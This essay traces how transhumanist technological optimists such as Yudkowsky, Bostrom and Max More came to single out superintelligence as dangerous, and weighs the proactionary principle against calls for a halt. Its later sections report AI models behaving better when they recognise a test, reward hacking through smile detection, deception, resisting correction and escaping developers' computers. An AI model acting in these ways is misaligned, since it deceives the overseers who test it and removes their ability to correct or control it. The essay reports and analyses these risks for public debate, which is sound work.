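# AI risk advocates who are technological optimists and make an exception for AI

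## Who holds this position and why so many of them came from transhumanism

Several of the people best known for warning that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity are enthusiastic about nearly every other technology. They think technology has on the whole made life far better, and that people should keep inventing even when an invention makes others uneasy, as with slowing ageing or editing genes. They make an exception for superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, and think nobody should build it until people know how to make it safe. This exception for AI rests on an engineering estimate of what such a machine would do, and doesn't imply that there are things humans should never make.

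Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist who has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, is the clearest case. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview for Scientific American's former blog network, Horgan asked him what he would do first as king of the world. Yudkowsky said he would make hiring as easy as it was in 1900, reduce the obstacles to building houses, limit copyright to 28 years, and tax land and consumption instead of income. For AI, by contrast, he imagined a Manhattan Project on an island, where well-paid researchers could work on parts of the problem without their publications bringing the end of the world closer. He doubted that any law could delay AI for long, though he later argued for a halt anyway.

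An outsider who hears a technologist say "don't build this" is likely to think of some old stories. Prometheus steals fire from Zeus, gives it to humans and suffers terribly for it. In Genesis, the people of Babel start a tower to reach heaven, and God confuses their language and scatters them. In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature and loses the people he loves to it. The hubris frame is the habit of seeing dangerous invention this way, as a violation of proper human limits.

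Transhumanists are familiar with the charge of playing God, because their opponents have used it against them. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) lists the Greek idea of hubris among the roots of "bioconservatism", the movement against using technology to expand human capacities. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who took part in some of the history he describes, also quotes the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who wrote in the 1920s that "the chemical or physical inventor is always a Prometheus", meaning that every great invention has struck somebody as an insult to a god. People who grew up on Haldane's side of that argument had learned to ignore complaints about playing God, so they would have needed a different sort of reason to stop developing a technology.

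### The Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The word goes back at least to the biologist Julian Huxley in 1957, but the movement relevant here formed around Max More. More grew up in Bristol and studied at Oxford in the mid-1980s. While there, according to The Observer (1995), he became the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor for cryonics, the freezing of a body in the hope that later medicine can revive it. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and met Tom Morrow there. In 1988 the two published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine, using "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 according to Bostrom, or in 1990 according to the Lifeboat Foundation's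 *The Principles of Extropy*, which dates the institute's email list to 1991.

The Extropians were the circle around this institute and its list from the late 1980s into the 2000s. In 1995 the Ottawa Citizen described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians who thought it was time to forget "eco-panic" and limits to growth. Their principles included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism". These views made the group an unlikely source of the gloomiest predictions about AI.

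The mailing list probably mattered more than the principles. Bostrom recalls that the quality of transhumanist lists varied, "putting it mildly", but he thinks their best discussions were well ahead of anything in print about future technologies. Many regulars never joined an organization. The more thoughtful regulars he names include Robin Hanson, an economist who later argued with Yudkowsky at length, and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden.

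Bostrom himself took part in the transhumanist movement. In an October 1997 post, *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, he listed the existing groups (one in Sweden, one in the Netherlands, some "Bostropians" in Boston, and the Extropy Institute) and said he was about to meet the philosopher David Pearce to plan a British association (Bostrom 1997). By February 1998 the plan had become the World Transhumanist Association. In *Announcement*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that the association aimed to make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline, and promised that it would make the public aware of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies it hoped for.

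In 2002 Nick Bostrom introduced the term existential risk for an event that would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and he ranked superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology high on his list of such risks. In his 2005 history of transhumanist thought, he discussed a proposal by the bioethicist George Annas and two colleagues to make inheritable genetic modification of humans a "crime against humanity". He rejected that label for genetic changes that improve health, memory or lifespan. But he wrote that it could be a crime against humanity to create a single entity able to destroy the human race, such as a superintelligent machine, without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features.

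The movement as a whole took a milder position in the Transhumanist Declaration. The March 2009 version calls for heavy funding both to reduce existential risks and to preserve life and health. It also says that "although all progress is change, not all change is progress," but it does not single out AI.

### The Singularity Institute

One idea that circulated on these lists was the Singularity, the expected point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee. The statistician I. J. Good had described the mechanism in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity could design a better machine still, and the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Bostrom's history quotes this claim without Good's condition that the machine be docile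 enough to tell us how to keep it under control. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. A singularitarian is someone who hopes to bring about the Singularity and to do it well.

Yudkowsky became a transhumanist as a teenager. According to *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a scathing New Statesman profile by Watkins (2025), he left mainstream schooling after a burnout at eleven, discovered transhumanism through a popular book by Ed Regis and the Singularity through Vinge, and had joined the message boards by his late teens. The next steps came quickly, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He published "The Singularitarian Principles" on 1 January 2000 and opened his own mailing list, SL4, in February. In May he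 rushed out a version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" in time for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had founded with Christine Peterson. On 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins.

Watkins writes that the institute, now famous for its warnings about AI, originally aimed to create a transhuman AI, starting from a programming language of Yudkowsky's own design. It eventually gave up this plan. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's early name for a superintelligence built to act for humanity's good, which later writers call "aligned". He thought a list of rules like Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics would not be enough, because simple rules would have deadly side effects. He proposed instead that the machine work out what people would decide if they were better informed and understood themselves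 better.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's early money came from the same sort of people, including the investor Peter Thiel, who has since turned against this kind of caution. The institute took its present name in 2013, and its sources of support changed too. By June 2022 it had received almost $15 million in grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

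### Yudkowsky's upbringing

Yudkowsky described his starting point in *Raised in Technophilia*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences. His father used to say that if the present system had existed a century earlier, it would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's answer to Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome, who were predicting exhausted resources and mass famine. The Extropians wanted to forget about these same limits to growth.

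He came to see history as one long contest between scientists and engineers and the people who opposed them. The scientists and engineers had raised living standards, which made possible democracy, a middle class and the end of slavery. Their opponents had resisted smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth, steam engines and the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. He especially disliked a third group, whom he calls pretenders to Deep Wisdom, who gravely observe that technology has risks as well as benefits and then set up a committee. He asks whether humanity would have done better with committees to oversee the adoption of fire.

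Yudkowsky also cited casualty estimates. After Hanson wrote about slow drug approval in the United States, a commenter brought up thalidomide, which caused birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the US, where little of it reached patients. Yudkowsky replied by pointing to the people who die waiting for drugs. His source estimated that the longer American process prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes between 20,000 and 120,000 by delaying good drugs. On those figures, delay causes four to twenty-four times as many casualties as it prevents, not counting the harm from drugs that nobody developed because approval was too slow and expensive. The range is too wide to be a reliable measurement, and it comes from a single source that he does not examine. The estimates do explain his prejudice, because deaths from delayed drugs are harder to see than birth defects and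 may never be counted.

Yudkowsky's upbringing made it hard for him to worry about anything. He writes that any step back from full speed ahead felt like joining the committee people. His attitude first began to change in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology, when he noticed that the survival of intelligent life was at stake and not only individual lives. He does not blame Pournelle for how long this took. Pournelle had written repeatedly that in space, a person who seals a pressure suit carelessly once is dead, but the young Yudkowsky thought of this as something that happened to minor characters.

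### Why the enthusiasts asked first

People who thought superintelligence was impossible, or centuries away, could leave it to novelists to imagine what it would do. The Extropians and people in nearby circles thought it was possible within their own lifetimes, and they hoped to benefit from it. Anyone who hopes a machine will cure ageing has to ask why it would do that, and then it is natural to ask what it might do instead.

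Their optimism also made an AI catastrophe look like a bigger loss. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the loss of humanity's potential, even if people survive, and the Transhumanist Declaration says this potential is "still mostly unrealized". Someone who expects the future to look much like the present sees less to lose by that standard.

These advocates had a precedent in Eric Drexler, who was eager for molecular machines but worried about them before anyone took that position on AI. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) argued that the machines were feasible and posed serious strategic dangers, and he founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for them.

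Transhumanism did not automatically make people worry about these risks. Yudkowsky's opponents in the nanotechnology argument were fellow technophiles who thought defence would be easy. Bostrom writes only that existential risk was a central preoccupation for "some transhumanists", and he names Drexler, Yudkowsky and himself. His association had about 3,000 members at the time.

Some critics offer a less flattering explanation. Watkins thinks Yudkowsky was never really writing about AI and was always writing "about and against death", and he quotes the eulogy Yudkowsky wrote after his younger brother died in 2004, at nineteen. Grief over that death can't have started Yudkowsky's work on AI, since his institute was already four years old. A general hatred of death could have, and a transhumanist would hardly deny having one. Horgan made a similar charge to Yudkowsky directly, calling the Singularity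 an escapist fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalysing people, because some people would be escapists whether a self-improving AI ran away to superintelligence or fizzled. He seems right that psychology can't settle whether the danger is real, but the critics may be partly right about why this particular group was the first to worry about it.

### How typical this origin is

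A number of the founders of AI safety came from transhumanism, but the same can't safely be said of the field as a whole. There seems to be no published survey of whether AI safety researchers hold transhumanist views, so the best available evidence comes from LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started.

In the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, 1,552 of 1,618 respondents (95.9%) would consider having a child genetically modified for at least one reason, and 85.5% would do it to prevent an inheritable disease. That same year, the Pew Research Center asked 4,685 American adults about gene editing to give babies a much reduced risk of disease, and MIT Technology Review reported that 48% were in favour and 50% against. The questions differ in wording, and the LessWrong respondents chose to take part, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Cryonics,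 which almost nobody signs up for, is also unusually popular on the site. *LessWrong and cryonics* notes that about a sixth of the site's veterans had signed up in the 2012 survey, although they gave it a lower chance of working than newcomers did. However, most LessWrong readers do not work on AI safety, and many people who do may never have read the site.

Surveys of people in the field have mostly not focused on ties to transhumanism. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on their demographics, personality and views about the research. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated statements from 1 to 5, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers averaged 4.71, but academics and engineers still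 averaged above 3.7. Concern this high outside safety research can be explained without a transhumanist origin.

Some of the best-known AI risk advocates don't have a transhumanist background. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, a generation before the Extropian movement began. Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to the subject from computer science. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Hinton and Bengio did much of the work that made modern AI possible, and both signed the May 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

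Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, fits this position least well. His 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" is one of the most famous early warnings about AI, but he also wanted to give up whole lines of work in nanotechnology and genetics, so he was not a technological optimist who made an exception for AI.

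## The proactionary principle and its uneasy fit with caution about AI

Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute, wrote the proactionary principle, a general rule for deciding when to restrict a technology. It protects the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Yudkowsky's complaints about slow drug approval closely match the principle, so it is a fair test of whether someone who generally favors technology can consistently ask AI developers to wait. More has used it to argue against a halt to AI development.

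The principle grew out of the institute's Vital Progress Summit of 2004, which the futurist Natasha Vita-More chaired. The keynote speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute. Max More then drafted the principle for public comment.

### The rule More wanted to replace

The summit's target was the precautionary principle, the rule that governments should restrict a new technology until somebody has shown that it is safe enough. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More traces it to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* and notes that it has no agreed wording. The Wingspread Declaration, a strong version, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens harm, even if scientists haven't fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. The Rio Declaration of 1992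 is weaker. It covers only serious or irreversible damage, and it only rules out using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A writer in the magazine *Regulation* (2002) thought that no reasonable person could object to the weakest versions, but that the strongest would require a fundamental rethinking of regulation.

More objects to all of them. He thinks people who apply the principle imagine the worst about an invention, assume that doing without it does no harm, and worry about hypothetical dangers while infection and hunger kill people now. He says they also forget that regulation can do harm by slowing growth, since poorer countries have worse health. He cites the biochemist Bruce Ames, who found that almost all human exposure to dangerous chemicals comes from natural ones, although the public mostly fears synthetic ones. He also complains that the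 principle makes inventors look reckless before anyone has examined the evidence, and that it abandons the common law, which holds people liable for the injuries they cause in proportion to the foreseeable risk. He says that if earlier generations had followed the principle, there would be no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

His alternative has seven clauses, which in shortened form are:

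1. The freedom to innovate is valuable, so those who propose a restriction bear the burden of proof.
2. Judge risks by the available science instead of popular perception, and allow for common biases in reasoning.
3. Deal with known and proven threats to health and the environment before hypothetical ones.
4. Treat technological risks on the same basis as natural risks, and count the benefits of technology in full.
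5. Estimate what people would lose by abandoning a technology, including the costs and risks of the substitutes.
6. Consider restrictions only if the possible harm has both significant probability and significant severity. Where the activity also brings benefits, discount the harm by how well people could adapt to it. Keep any restriction in proportion to the probable effects.
7. When choosing among restrictions, put human and other intelligent life before other species, and threats to human health before threats to the environment alone (within reason). Put immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones.

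### A new drug

Suppose a company has a heart drug that works well in trials but damages the livers of a few patients. Regulators normally make the company show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, which is close to the precautionary rule. Clause 1 would reverse this, so the regulator would have to make the case for keeping the drug off the market. Under clause 2, the regulator would look at the trial data and disregard frightening headlines. Clause 3 favours the drug, because heart disease is known to kill and a side effect that no trial has found is hypothetical. Under clause 4, a death from heart disease counts as much as a death from the drug.

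Under clause 5, the regulator would also count the patients who die while they wait and the side effects of the older drugs they take in the meantime. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute makes the same point about slow approval in *Science Versus Presumption in Assessing Risk* (2011), arguing that blood transfusions and MRI scans bring small new risks but remove much larger ones. Clause 6 would allow some restriction if the liver damage were common and severe enough, but doctors can adapt to it by testing patients' blood and stopping the drug early. The regulator might therefore require blood tests, or keep the drug from people with liver disease, without banning it. When choosing between safeguards, the regulator would follow clause 7 and put one that prevents permanent liver failure ahead of one that prevents nausea.

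More's principle suits drugs because people can discover that a drug is harmful and recover from the mistake, although its victims may not. Thalidomide was a disaster, but doctors worked out that it was causing birth defects, and the companies selling it in its main markets withdrew it. More says being proactive includes "learning by acting", which is possible only if some people survive the mistake.

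### A superintelligence

Now suppose a company proposes to build a superintelligence, and well-informed people disagree about whether it would kill everyone.

Clause 1 weakens the case for waiting the most, because it requires advocates of a halt to prove the danger. People usually prove that something is dangerous by pointing to those it has harmed, but nobody can test a superintelligence on a small group first. The advocates could offer theoretical arguments and evidence from weaker systems, but the company could always reply that these are inconclusive. If More's burden of proof is anything like proof beyond reasonable doubt, nobody could meet it until it was too late.

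Clause 3 is nearly as unfavourable, since malaria is a known threat, while extinction by AI is hypothetical and will remain so for as long as people exist. But More's reason for the clause is that money, time and effort are limited, so whatever goes to speculative dangers is unavailable for real ones. That is a good argument against moving a malaria budget into AI safety, but a weaker one against forbidding a company to build something, which takes little from that budget. Clause 5 covers the other drawbacks of a prohibition.

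Clause 2 doesn't justify dismissing the worry about AI as popular fear, because some of the leading scientists in the field share it and others reject it. The clause's allowance for bias applies to both sides, since a person who badly wants a cure for ageing has a motive to think AI will be safe.

Clause 4 can support caution, although it looks like a protection for technology. If astronomers announced a 1% chance that an asteroid would kill everyone, hardly anyone would call the danger too speculative for government action. Treating technological risks on the same basis as natural ones means that a 1% chance of extinction from a machine deserves the same response. Clause 5 counts against caution, because the hoped-for benefits of superintelligence include a cure for ageing, and so the losses from waiting might be enormous. However, More wrote the clause about abandoning a technology. A halt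 that ends once the machine can be made safe would lose only the benefits of the years in between.

Clause 6 gives the best support for restricting superintelligence. Extinction is as severe as harm to humanity can get, and because nobody would be left to adapt, the discount for adaptation drops to zero. A proportionate restriction could therefore be very strict. But the clause also requires "significant probability", and More doesn't say how high a probability counts as significant.

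Under clause 7, superintelligence ranks near the top of More's priorities because it threatens human life irreversibly, but it also ranks lower because the threat is less certain and perhaps more distant than many others. In 2007 Econlib printed several clauses from a later version, which kept these priorities, and a reader commented that More should add *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") to avoid being "dangerously misleading". The reader was right. With that addition, immediate threats come before distant ones only if the two are otherwise alike, which a bad flu season and human extinction are not. Clause 7 also only helps choose among restrictions, so by itself it can't justify having none.

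None of the seven clauses mentions consent, which is surprising for such a libertarian text. Nobody could opt out of the risks from a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse the heart drug. The closest More comes is praising the common law, which makes people pay for the injuries they cause to others, but this would not protect bystanders if none of them survived to sue. Someone who favours the exception for AI could reasonably add a clause protecting people from risks they never agreed to take, on the grounds that the principle is built on freedom.

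Other opponents of the precautionary principle already make exceptions. A 2019 post on the Technology Liberation Front blog argues that strong precaution ends trial and error, including in regulation. But it also says that some preemptive controls "will still be needed in many circumstances", and gives genetic editing as a possible example.

### How improbable a disaster must be before people can ignore it

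In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposes a rule that could fill the gap in clause 6. The worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He offers the title as a slogan, hoping it will become as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He wrote the piece after the journal *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that people should stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI already poses other risks.

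His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' seals, had warned that the seals could fail in the cold, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management claimed to be aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price admits that the AI case is less clear, because the *Challenger* engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas AI has leading experts on both sides. But superintelligence could put eight billion people at risk, compared with seven on the shuttle. He suggests commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, as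 a better standard, and treats even that as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept.

Price's rule follows from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, and *C* the cost of a measure that would prevent it. The measure is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / *L*. For a given *C*, this threshold falls as *L* grows. If eight billion lives are at stake and the measure's cost is equivalent to losing 80 million lives, the threshold is 1%. If the cost is equivalent to losing 8,000 lives, the threshold is one in a million.

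More could accept all of this. In his short summary of the principle, he already favours measures that are "proportionate to the probability and magnitude of impacts" and have "a high expectation value". He would only have to let the meaning of "significant probability" vary with the severity of the harm. But he would probably insist that people estimate *C* honestly, and Price is open to criticism on this point. A risk of one in ten million, applied to eight billion people, gives 800 expected deaths. Malaria kills several hundred thousand people every year, so if a superintelligence could cure it, Price's aviation standard would be far too strict on a simple count of lives. To defend the standard, Price would have to give great weight to future generations, or to the survival of humanity for its own sake.

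The two men differ more seriously over the burden of proof. Price says it falls on those who want to dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it would be much worse than wrongly worrying about it. He compares this with criminal courts, which put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. More puts the burden on those who want restrictions. The positions are compatible as long as nobody proposes a restriction, since Price mostly asks people to take the risk seriously and fund work on it. His argument conflicts with clause 1 once somebody proposes a halt.

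Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on Price's rule. He thinks extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods, because of how such a machine would behave. If he is right, he can accept More's burden of proof and claim to have met it. The rule matters more to people who put the danger at 5% or 1%, because their case depends on how small a probability can justify a drastic measure.

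### Max More and David Wood

More opposed restrictions on AI from the start of the public debate in 2023. In "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress" he called the proposed six-month pause on training the most powerful systems "a terrible idea", and thought tougher measures even worse. He made his case more fully in the essay "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", arguing that people should weigh the potential benefits of superintelligence as well as its potential harms. He also wrote that precautionary regulation reduces learning by forbidding trial and error.

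The essay borrows the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions for AI to wipe out humanity. According to the list, the AI must have real intelligence, be agentic (able to pursue goals by itself), be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and be deceptive. If all eight are required, the chance of disaster is the product of their probabilities, or about 0.4% if each is 50%.

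The futurist David Wood (2023) replied to More with three objections in *The rise of AI*. One was that More had offered only two choices, stopping in fear or rushing ahead, and had left out responsible development. Wood compared AI to a river in front of a beautiful valley, where a traveller might look for a safe place to build a bridge.

His second objection was that advanced AI can go wrong in many ways, including hacking, design flaws, surprising environments and interactions with other AIs, so the probabilities should be added. He groups the failures into four families. If each had an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 11.5%.

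Both methods can be correct, because a person should multiply the steps within one route to disaster and add up the different routes. The multiplication is easy to get wrong, though, because some items on Krishnan's list make others more likely (a capable agent with an alien morality has good reason to deceive people), and each probability should take that into account. Raising all eight from 50% to 90% raises the product from 0.4% to 43%, so the method alone can't settle how likely disaster is. Wood also doubted that every item on the list was necessary, and "unique" does look unnecessary, since several hostile AIs would hardly be safer than one.

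Wood's third objection bears most directly on the exception for AI. He distinguishes between local harm, which people can learn from, and global ruin. He accepts that regulators should often let people make harmful mistakes, but he thinks ruin calls for a different mentality. This is very nearly the reasoning behind the exception for AI, and Wood is also enthusiastic about technology, hoping that AI will bring a "sustainable superabundance".

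More answered in the comments three days later. He rejected the first objection, pointing out that his essay listed measures that would slow AI development compared with doing nothing. He wanted to hold the creators and users of AI accountable through existing liability law, product recalls, property and contract law, and insurance. He conceded the second objection and admitted that he had been uneasy about multiplying the probabilities. He wrote that Wood's approach made sense for the full range of AI risks, but that he had been discussing only the scenario in which AI kills everyone. On regulation, he said that Wood's closing suggestions were compatible with his own, but that a central department of AI would almost certainly do harm. He cited American nuclear regulation and the tendency of industries to capture their regulators.

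His warning about regulators is sensible, but the reply does not distinguish recoverable harm from irrecoverable harm. Liability, recalls and insurance work after an accident, by making somebody pay for it or by taking the product away. They can deter a company that expects to survive its own mistake, but they would do nothing after an extinction and may do little to restrain a company that believes its machine is safe.

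Max More is an awkward target for both accelerationists and their critics, because he has never defended speed for its own sake. His website describes the proactionary principle as a way to minimise the dangers of progress as well as to maximise its benefits. In a later conversation that Turing Church wrote up, he doubted that transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, would lead to superintelligence or soon solve a problem as hard as ageing. That doubt makes a halt seem less necessary, but it also weakens one objection to a halt. If these systems won't cure ageing soon, holding them back for a few years would do little harm to the people who are dying of it.

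### Does existential risk bring precaution back?

The sociologist Steve Fuller wrote a book on the proactionary principle with Veronika Lipinska. In a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued that transhumanists' worry about existential risk had given "a new lease on life" to the precautionary principle, which they had long opposed. He grants that Bostrom doesn't want to stop AI research, but argues that once people accept that a small chance of annihilation outweighs everything else, some will reasonably ask why anyone should continue it. He compares the reasoning to Pascal's wager, which holds that a doubter should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. A commentator on the Lifeboat Foundation site calls Bostrom's idea of risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats radical change as a threat and ignores the opportunities.

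Fuller recommends preparing for recovery. In the Cold War the strategist Herman Kahn asked how to rebuild after a nuclear war that killed between a quarter and half of humanity, and Fuller wants the same kind of planning now. He prefers tools that are easy to repair to tools designed to withstand every foreseeable stress. He expects innovations made for the day after doomsday to be useful even if doomsday never comes, and cites the internet, which he says the US developed to keep communications going after a nuclear attack. (Several people who worked on the early network have denied that this was its purpose.)

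He is right that the exception for AI is precautionary in form. Advocates who say that nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to make it safe are applying something close to the Wingspread rule to one technology. They could use Rio's weaker version instead, since its wording about serious or irreversible damage easily covers extinction, but that is still a version of the principle More set out to replace. The comparison with Pascal is less convincing because it doesn't work against someone who thinks disaster is likely. It does work against someone who would halt AI over a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, and it should worry Price, whose threshold for taking a risk seriously keeps falling as the stakes rise.

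Fuller's case depends on his claim that humans lack the power to make anything that could kill everyone but are strong enough to recover from their mistakes. He gives little argument for this. If he is right, superintelligence poses the same kind of risk as a drug, on a larger scale, and More's clauses handle it well. Kahn's plan depends on there being survivors, so it is useless if Fuller is wrong.

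### More, Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Vita-More in January 2026

Some of the old Extropians argued about this on 9 January 2026, at an online event of Humanity+, the organisation that grew out of the World Transhumanist Association. The Human+ AI Project, which organised the event, describes an unmoderated discussion that Kurzweil opened. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary with quotations, gives the fullest account. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) agrees with it on the main points, although its writer says he is firmly pro-AI.

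More repeated that the calculation should include the danger of not building AI, because ageing is killing everyone. He also feared that preventing AI development would require a global authoritarian regime, which would itself threaten human freedom. This argument repeats the reasoning of clause 5 and adds liberty to what would be lost. He found Yudkowsky's scenarios compelling as stories but unproven, and asked why many AIs with different training and pressures would all turn against people. He suggested that some might accept a good-enough result or make trade-offs.

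Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly, would treat people much as an AI with one goal would. He said Bill Gates wants many things and still isn't going to hand you a billion dollars. On the project's page, Vita-More argues that thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser (an AI that destroys the world to make paperclips) assume rigid goals and ignore the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. Yudkowsky's reply addresses her point about rigid goals but doesn't show that feedback would fail. For that, he relies on the claim that today's methods produce "black boxes" whose workings nobody understands.

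Vita-More proposed "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to the preferences AI systems express. She thinks all relationships need some slack, and that it is a mistake to rely purely on restraining machines. Mindplex quotes her telling the other three that they were all good people who had known each other for decades and still weren't aligned.

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg took a position between More and Yudkowsky. He hopes that several imperfect safeguards, layered like slices of Swiss cheese so that the holes don't line up, could make AI safe enough, though he conceded that the layers will eventually fail. He also distinguished dangers that need control from the top, such as nuclear weapons, from those that many independent defenders can handle, such as computer viruses, and placed AI somewhere in between. A supporter of More's principle could accept that distinction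 and still apply the principle elsewhere. On nearer-term risks, Sandberg said that he had come close to synthesising a bioweapon with the help of a language model. The summary gives too little detail to judge how close, but if he is right, misuse of AI fits clause 3's category of known threats better than superintelligence does.

When Vita-More asked what to do about countries that cheat, Yudkowsky imagined the United States and China agreeing that nobody may build superintelligence, and then bombing North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons when it broke the agreement. This was far from the insurance and liability law that More favoured. Yet Yudkowsky told the others that their differences were about predicted facts and "not value differences". He also had some hope for making humans more intelligent, a very old transhumanist ambition, and recommended it as the cautious choice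 because many people start out friendly and others can check whether they stay that way.

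## The reasons given for treating AI as uniquely dangerous

If Yudkowsky was right that he and the other Extropians disagreed only about predicted facts, the exception for AI has to rest on facts about superintelligence that don't hold for drugs, dams or skyscrapers. Advocates give seven reasons. Superintelligence could kill everyone, and nobody would get a second try after a failure. The machine would pursue goals and might resist correction, and it could improve itself quickly. Its developers don't understand the systems they train. Intelligence is useful for nearly everything, and attackers might gain more from it than defenders. Some of these reasons also apply to other technologies, so anyone who cites them against AI has to say what they imply for those technologies.

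Yudkowsky gave an early version of the case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. The chapter treats Friendly AI as a hard problem that people should start on at once. His later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much gloomier. The warning in its title is limited to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site.

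### One chance to get it right

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, included badly programmed superintelligence in a list of ways that intelligent life on Earth might go extinct. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He ranked the list roughly by probability and put superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think losing control of superhuman AI is the default outcome of building it.

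No experiment can confirm in advance that AI will cause extinction, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears only on the steps that might lead there. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) thinks some of those steps are still in question.

Bostrom set existential risks apart because people can't manage them by trial and error, the way they have managed car accidents, epidemics and even world wars. Yudkowsky and Soares add that practice on weaker systems may not help much. In their account, a gap separates AI that is too weak to overpower humanity from AI that is strong enough. Developers can test their safety methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it, on the first try. The 2008 chapter gives an example of how testing could mislead them, in which programmers reward a machine whenever it sees a smiling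 human face. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by doing things that people like, so it looks friendly. Once it is strong enough, it could fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Steven Adler points out in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that by then the machine might have broken out of its developers' computers and spread across the internet like a virus, and nobody could unplug it.

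A 2025 experiment gives some support to the worry that AI systems may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take forbidden actions in secret. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to about 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was in a test, and behaved better when it did. Nobody knows how much of the improvement would remain outside the laboratory.

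The book compares the task with launching space probes and building nuclear reactors. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes one probe, Mars Observer, which NASA launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. Engineers lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it should have entered orbit around Mars. Their best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve that nobody could fly out to replace, then collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted.

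The comparison to space probes explains why a machine that nobody can repair is hard to get right the first time. But NASA could send another probe after losing one, and Mars Global Surveyor reached orbit in 1997. The comparison doesn't explain why a failed superintelligence would prevent a second attempt. For that, the advocates' argument also depends on the machine acting against the people trying to fix it.

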